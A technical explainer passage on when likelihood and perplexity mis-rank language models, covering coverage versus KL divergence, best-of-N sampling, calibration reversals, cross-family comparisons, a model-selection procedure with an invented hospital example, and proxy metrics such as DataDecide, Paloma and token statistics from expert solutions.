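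KL divergence fell steadily over 50,000 training steps. Coverage improved at first, then worsened as the model moved probability from the rarer rule to the more common one. In the version published in 2026, Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints at 4, 8 and 12 samples. KL and coverage predicted success about equally well with few samples, but coverage predicted it better with more, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best.

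A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that the model can't distinguish the two kinds of graph, and gives probability q to the path under the common rule and 1 − q to the path under the rare one:

| q | Average loss, in nats | 1 sample | 4 samples | 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 93.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Setting q to 0.9 gives the lowest possible loss and higher accuracy with one sample, but lower accuracy with 12, because the model still misses the rare path in 28% of the graphs that need it.

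The team built this task to create a conflict, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are. They could compute KL and coverage exactly because they had written the rules that generated the data. Nobody knows P for ordinary text, and there the models' probabilities alone are enough to rank them by KL but not by coverage.

Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between models as a substitute. For each model and each rival, the tester counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the model does. The winner is the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the example of models A and B with N = 50, B beats A by that margin on 1% of questions and A beats B by it on 99%, so A wins. The tournament needs only the probabilities that a tester already computes for held-out likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage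 is nearly as good as the best candidate's, though at a somewhat larger N.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to training with a method that fine-tunes a model as usual but skips the examples on which its loss has already fallen most. On a similar graph task, ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest cross-entropy and the best accuracy with one sample, while three versions of the filtering had clearly higher pass@8. They had tuned the filters for pass@8, which favours the filters, but the earlier experiment showed the same conflict with cross-entropy.

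They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured pass@16 for 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. Filtering improved it in 15, by up to 17 percentage points, while its effect on single-sample accuracy was mixed. The advantage carried over to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed. These are the results for one coding benchmark, MBPP+:

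| Fine-tuning | 1 sample | 16 samples | 1 sample, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Filtered | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |

The filtered model started out less accurate, but after reinforcement learning its single-sample accuracy was higher than the unfiltered model's in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. These results are strong evidence that coverage matters in a real language model, but only indirect evidence that held-out likelihood would have picked the wrong version, because they compare accuracy rather than likelihood.

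### A wrong copy with almost perfect perplexity

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a result about single answers rather than repeated samples. The model's task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Its prompt is the string followed by a stop symbol, and it writes the copy by taking its most likely token at each step.

The proof relies on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to *compact* decoder-only Transformers, meaning those whose numerical codes for tokens and positions stay within fixed limits however long the text is. According to Veličković and colleagues, this covers most of the position codes in common use. For any such model and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that if two prompts of equal length end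 in the same token and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, their next-token probabilities are within ε of each other. Attention averages over the whole text, so changing a small enough share of the tokens can't change the result much.

Suppose that, for every length, a model correctly copies some string of that length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below ½. Flipping one bit of such a string, if it is long enough, changes less than a share δ of the prompt, so the model's probabilities barely change and it wrongly writes the original string instead of the altered one.

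The mistake barely changes perplexity. Suppose the string has 10,000 bits, and the model assigns probability 0.999 to each bit it expects and 0.001 to the flipped one. The mistake adds 6.9 nats to the string's negative log-likelihood, or 0.0007 per bit. Perplexity is 1.0017 on the string it copies wrongly and 1.0010 on the one it copies correctly. This difference approaches zero as the string gets longer. If the model is certain of every bit in the original string, log-perplexity on the wrongly copied string also approaches zero.

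Veličković and colleagues condition each bit's probability on the model's own earlier outputs, whereas held-out likelihood conditions on the true earlier tokens. If the flipped bit is the last one, the two calculations are the same, so the result also holds for ordinary perplexity.

The theorem compares two strings under one model, so it does not directly address choosing between models, which requires comparing them on the same string. A second model that copied the altered string correctly, with the same probability of 0.999 on every bit, would have a perplexity of 1.0010 and would still rank first, but by a tiny margin. If it copied every bit correctly with a probability of only 0.99, its perplexity would be 1.010, and it would rank below the model that makes the mistake.

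The theorem doesn't give the length at which copying fails, which depends on the model and could be very large. But the effect appears at practical lengths. Veličković and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 copy strings of zeros that ended in a one. As the strings got longer, the model assigned a lower probability to the final one, and its perplexity moved closer to its perplexity on a string of all zeros. The trend was noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early stop. In a related test, Pasten and colleagues had several language models continue a sequence of 190 zeros. Changing one of the zeros at random never changed the next token in 100 attempts per model.

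### How much accuracy confidence has to buy

Veličković and colleagues also work out when perplexity prefers the less accurate of two models. They take a task with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. If it is right on a share a of the questions, its average loss is

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

An equal-perplexity curve joins all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same loss. If a model's confidence changes to c′, the accuracy that would keep its loss at L is

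a′ = (L + log(1 − c′)) ÷ (log(1 − c′) − log c′)

Start with a model that guesses at random, with an accuracy of 50% and a confidence of 0.6. If confidence rises to 0.9, accuracy has to reach 72.3% just to keep the same perplexity. Now start with a model that is right 90% of the time, also with a confidence of 0.6. If confidence rises to 0.8, accuracy can fall to 76.3% before perplexity gets worse. The following pairs are on the wrong side of those two points:

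| Pair | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss, in nats | Perplexity prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.714 | this model |
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.765 | |
| 2 | 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 | |
| 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 | this model |

In both pairs the less accurate model has lower perplexity, because the more accurate model is overconfident in the first pair and underconfident in the second.

These reversals require poor calibration. If each model's confidence equals its accuracy, the loss depends only on accuracy, and above 50% accuracy it always falls as accuracy rises. The loss would therefore always rank two of these simple models correctly. Real models' confidence varies from question to question, so calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the loss ranks them correctly.

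To see how often reversals happen in practice, the team trained a Transformer to determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 5,000. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and a measure of accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident. This is one small model on a task that Transformers are known to find difficult at new lengths, but it is a plausible warning about using perplexity on text unlike the training data.

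### Which results hold across families

The definition of coverage and the two best-of-N results apply to any pair of probability distributions, including those defined by autoregressive models, normalizing flows and diffusion models. They assume that the samples come from the distribution whose probabilities the tester measured. Lee and colleagues' latent variable translators break this assumption because they build each translation from a single value of the hidden variables. A masked diffusion model that fills several blanks at once also breaks it if the tester measured its likelihood one token at a time.

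Likelihood bounds cause another problem for the tournament. If a diffusion model's bound is 3 nats below its true log-likelihood on some answer, the rival's advantage on that answer appears e³ (about 20) times larger than it is. At N = 16, that error alone could make the diffusion model lose the comparison.

The theorem about likelihood training has stricter conditions. It assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that the candidate models include the true distribution. A translation model that picks its tokens independently can't meet the second condition when a sentence has two correct translations. Chen and colleagues give an example in which that condition fails and one of two candidate models has perfect coverage. With probability at least a quarter, maximum likelihood selects the other model, which fits most questions slightly better but gives some answers to a few questions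 far too little probability.

Veličković and colleagues' theorem covers one architecture within one family. It doesn't apply to state-space models, and changes to attention may weaken the effect. When Pasten and colleagues scaled attention with the length of the text, models became markedly more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The equal-perplexity formula, by contrast, is arithmetic and holds for any two models that choose between two answers with constant confidence.

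None of these results proves that likelihood should fail more often across families than within them, but coverage suggests a reason it might. Suppose that one model's values of log(P ÷ Q) have the same distribution as another's, shifted up by a constant. The first model then has the higher KL divergence, and its coverage is no better at any N, so the two measures can't conflict. Models built in the same way may come close to this, while models from different families are more likely to differ in where their large errors fall. One way to check would be to use the pairwise counts in the tournament, which show whether a model's lead in likelihood comes from many examples or only a few.

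## How to use likelihood when choosing between models

No theorem shows in advance whether likelihood will rank a particular set of candidate models correctly, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it on some of them first. The earlier evidence suggests the following procedure.

1. Choose text that resembles the task and that no candidate has seen. Private documents are safest, followed by text newer than every candidate. A developer who trains the candidates can instead delete every training document that shares a paragraph with the test text, as Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues did in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023). If the task has an input, as translation does, measure the probability of a good output given that input.
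2. Measure bits per byte, with the same context length and input format for every candidate. Paloma, the benchmark that Magnusson and colleagues built, scores each document separately and splits long ones into pieces that don't overlap. It aims for at least 100,000 tokens of each kind of text, because scores on small samples vary too much.
3. Record whether each figure is exact, an estimate or a bound. If a model's bound beats a rival's exact likelihood, the model really does have the better likelihood. If the bound is worse, the comparison is undecided. Generative perplexity can't replace a missing likelihood, because repetitive text improves it.
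4. Group the candidates by how they define probability and then by training data. When a developer keeps its data secret, the model series is a rough substitute. Chatbots and base models belong in separate groups.
5. Score a few models from each group on the real task, with the decoding settings that the finished system will use. Models of similar size are best, since otherwise size alone can make the two scores agree. If the plan is to fine-tune the chosen model, give all the candidates identical fine-tuning first.
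6. Count how many pairs the two scores put in the same order, separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups.
7. Use likelihood alone only for the kinds of pair on which the scores agreed. Elsewhere, use it to pick the best one or two models in each group, and decide between those on the task. If the system will draw many answers and keep the best, compare coverage as well as average loss.

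### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn doctors' notes into letters to patients. It has six candidates of similar size, three autoregressive and three masked diffusion models, and the models within each family share their training data. The staff measure the likelihood each model assigns to last month's letters, given the notes. Doctors then read 400 letters from each model, and the task score is the share they would send unchanged.

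| Model | Family | Bits per byte | Type of figure | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Autoregressive | 0.70 | Exact | 74% |
| A2 | Autoregressive | 0.74 | Exact | 69% |
| A3 | Autoregressive | 0.79 | Exact | 61% |
| D1 | Masked diffusion | 0.76 | Bound | 77% |
| D2 | Masked diffusion | 0.81 | Bound | 70% |
| D3 | Masked diffusion | 0.85 | Bound | 64% |

Likelihood and task score give the same ranking for all six within-family pairs but for only four of the nine cross-family pairs, so Kendall's tau is (10 − 5) ÷ 15 = 0.33.

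Some of the disagreement between likelihood and task quality may come from scoring the diffusion models with bounds instead of exact likelihoods. Turok and colleagues found that exact scoring lowered a masked model's loss by about 0.07 nats per token, or about 0.025 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. Subtracting that amount from the diffusion figures puts D1 ahead of A2 and D2 ahead of A3, so likelihood and task quality agree on six of the nine cross-family pairs. A1 still has a better likelihood than D1.

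Choosing by likelihood would give the hospital A1, which scores 3 points lower than D1. The largest loss would be 9 points, if the hospital could run only A3 and D2 and chose A3 for its higher likelihood. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proves that the largest score gap between two models that likelihood ranks in the wrong order is the most anyone can lose by choosing this way from any subset of the candidates. This gap is easier to interpret than a correlation because it is in the units of the task.

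The hospital should therefore compare A1 and D1 directly. 400 letters from each aren't enough, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, as large as the difference itself. With 1,600 letters from each, it would be about 1.5 points. Fewer might be enough if both models write from the same notes, since a difficult set of notes would then lower both scores.

In this example, the check took as much work as ignoring likelihood and testing every model. It saves work when there are many more candidates. If the hospital later trained forty new versions of D1, it could measure likelihood for all of them and have doctors read letters from only the best few. The doctors should also read letters from a couple of versions with poor likelihood, because new training settings can break the agreement between likelihood and quality, as high learning rates did in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

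### How little a few models prove

Three models can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a measure unrelated to task quality would still rank them correctly one time in six. For four models the chance is one in 24, and for five it is one in 120. The hospital found perfect agreement in two separate groups of three, which would happen by chance one time in 36.

A more lenient standard requires testing more models. If the tester accepts one misordered pair, a measure unrelated to task quality passes by chance one time in six with four models and one time in 24 with five.

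These odds also assume a single attempt. Someone who ranks three models on six kinds of text and keeps the best ranking has about a two-in-three chance of finding a perfect one, even if all six rankings are random.

Testing more models makes a coincidental correlation less likely, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose that nine of nineteen models answer every test question correctly and the other ten answer none correctly. A proxy measure gives a score of 1 to the nine good models and one bad one, and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the task score is exactly 0.9. If that bad model instead scores very slightly above 1, it ranks first, and the correlation still rounds to 0.90.

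Viola shows that a correlation of r over K candidates can rule out the worst possible outcome only if

1 − r² < 2.92 ÷ K

This result applies to choosing a model for each of several tasks in a table. With fifteen or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing about the quality of the chosen model. The BLEU paper reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judges, but over only five systems. Even that allows the chosen system to fall below the best one by about a fifth of the scale.

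These are worst cases, and ordinary errors cause much smaller losses. In Viola's simulations with random errors, the largest loss the correlation allowed was 31 to 180 times the actual loss. The worst cases are a good reason to test the finalists, but they don't show that using easier measures usually leads to bad choices. Shortlisting can also save a lot of work. Viola looked at eight evaluations that scored robot controllers with an easier substitute for real trials, usually a simulation. If the published success rates were exact, shortlisting with the substitute would have saved between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of the evaluations.

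### Loss on the correct answers

When likelihood on general text doesn't predict the task score, likelihood on the task's own correct answers can be used instead. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that differed in training data, where likelihood on general text is a less reliable predictor. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They then tried to predict from the small models which datasets would produce the best large ones.

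Each method was judged by its *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs of datasets that it puts in the right order. Ranking the datasets by the test scores of 150-million-parameter models reached about 80%. Without ties, tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so this is a tau of about 0.6.

With smaller models, the average probability of the correct answer predicted at least as well as accuracy, and better on five of ten multiple-choice tests. The improvement was greatest on two coding tests, where using this probability raised decision accuracy from a trivial level to about 80%. Small models solve almost none of the coding problems, so their accuracies are nearly the same, but the probabilities they give to correct programs differ. Using probability instead of accuracy made no difference on two mathematics tests.

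The advantage disappeared as the small models approached the size of the large ones. Accuracy tended to be the better predictor once a small model had more than about a tenth of the large model's compute. With small models, the combined probability of the right and wrong answers was about as good a predictor as the probability of the right answers alone. This suggests that the measure partly reflects how well a model predicts that kind of text, whether or not it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

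Viola also reanalysed these models and found a correlation of 0.977 between the test scores of the 530-million-parameter models and those of the largest models. Even with a correlation this high, you could still pick the worst dataset for every test.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using bits per byte on correct answers to make decisions with models of up to about a billion parameters, and task scores to make decisions about the final training run. To choose the mixture of training data, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and fitted a formula for each task that predicted bits per byte from the mixture. They then looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted average bits per byte across tasks, within the limits of the data they had.

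The team also dropped tests that were too noisy to support a decision. It dropped BoolQ, for example, because models kept switching between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". It kept four other benchmarks out of development so that it could use them after release to check that it hadn't merely tuned the model to its own tests.

When models differ only in design and share the same training data, ordinary held-out loss may be enough to choose between them. Lourie and colleagues suggest plotting loss against scores on a few easy tests, such as ARC-Easy, to see whether all the designs fall on one curve. They also found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. If a developer tries only a few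 settings per design, differences in loss may therefore reflect lucky settings rather than better designs.

It may also be possible to forecast task accuracy without likelihood. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two fitted constants predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The experiments covered models with up to 17 billion parameters.

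### Many kinds of text

Correct answers aren't always available, and a single general text can be misleading. Paloma measures likelihood on 546 kinds of English text and computer code from 16 sources. One model, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers and 14 on another collection that overlaps with it. The first collection includes the papers' typesetting code, which the web pages largely lack, so the gap probably has more to do with formatting than with science.

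An average over tokens also gives most of its weight to common ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that in one model, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of total loss. In a preliminary comparison with task scores, they found that higher likelihood on a given source of text correlated with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others. They warn against finding the text whose likelihood best predicts a favourite task and then optimising for likelihood on that text.

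Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, developed a systematic way to find predictive text. They measured the bits per byte of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. For each website, they then calculated

γ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rank(xₖ) − rank(xₗ))

where the sum runs over all pairs of models k and l, y is a model's error on a benchmark, and x is its bits per byte on the website. The value is high if models that make fewer errors also tend to predict the website's text better. Using ranks keeps a few models with extreme likelihoods from dominating the result.

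With so many websites and only 90 models, likelihoods on some websites will match a benchmark by luck. To guard against this, the team repeatedly left out a fifth of the models and predicted their benchmark ranking from their likelihoods on the selected websites. The predictions were generally accurate, even for models with unusual architectures such as Mamba, but less accurate for models with unusual training data, such as Phi. This matches the earlier finding that likelihood is more comparable across architectures than across datasets.

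The method was mainly meant for choosing training data, so the correlations could also be tested by training models on the data it selected. Models with 160 million parameters did better on benchmarks when trained on text from the selected websites than when trained on a random sample. The correlations were therefore more than coincidence, although in later experiments the method gave no benefit when the text had already been heavily filtered.

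### Token statistics from expert solutions

Reasoning models are harder to compare by likelihood, because post-training changes their probabilities and they normally write out their reasoning before answering. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have each model read a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. In *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) argues that a few such solutions will always be easier to obtain than a complete test, which may require human graders or special software.

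At every token, the method compares the model's prediction with what the expert wrote next. It might record whether the expert's token was the model's first guess, how far down the model's list it was, or how uncertain the model was. The result is a weighted average,

score = Σ wₜ mₜ ÷ Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ is a weight, which might be higher for rare tokens. Suppose that three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the model guesses the first and third correctly. The score is (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 1.2 = 0.83. Ten statistics and eight kinds of weight give 80 possible scores.

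The team compared 18 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks:

| Measure | Average correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
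| One score from the 80 | 0.54 |
| Three scores combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The single score selected most often was the share of tokens on which the model's first guess matched the expert's, with more weight on rare tokens. This score ignores the model's confidence. That may explain why it works better than loss for post-trained models, which are often overconfident.

The figure of 0.81 probably overstates how well the method would do on new models. The team chose or fitted each score using four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. Most of the models in the test had therefore already been used to choose or fit the scores. A model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks also usually does well on a fifth, but the paper's main results don't include the obvious comparison with ranking the models by their average score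 on the first four.

Patel and colleagues also applied the method to the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*. The best of the 80 scores had a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the datasets by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute as that score to do as well. But they seem to have picked the best score after comparing all 80 on these same datasets, which would inflate its measured accuracy. That score gave more weight to common tokens, whereas the best single score for reasoning models gave more weight to rare ones. The right score evidently depends on the comparison, so a tester needs some real task results to choose it.

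In a third experiment, they used early checkpoints of Olmo 3 to predict the model's final accuracy on ten benchmarks, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with the token statistics and 5.9 with loss on web text. The token statistics gave the best prediction on five of the ten benchmarks.

The team hasn't tested these scores on translation, open-ended writing or tasks with long inputs. The scores also require a model to predict each next token, so they suit autoregressive models but not the latent variable translators in Lee and colleagues' study.
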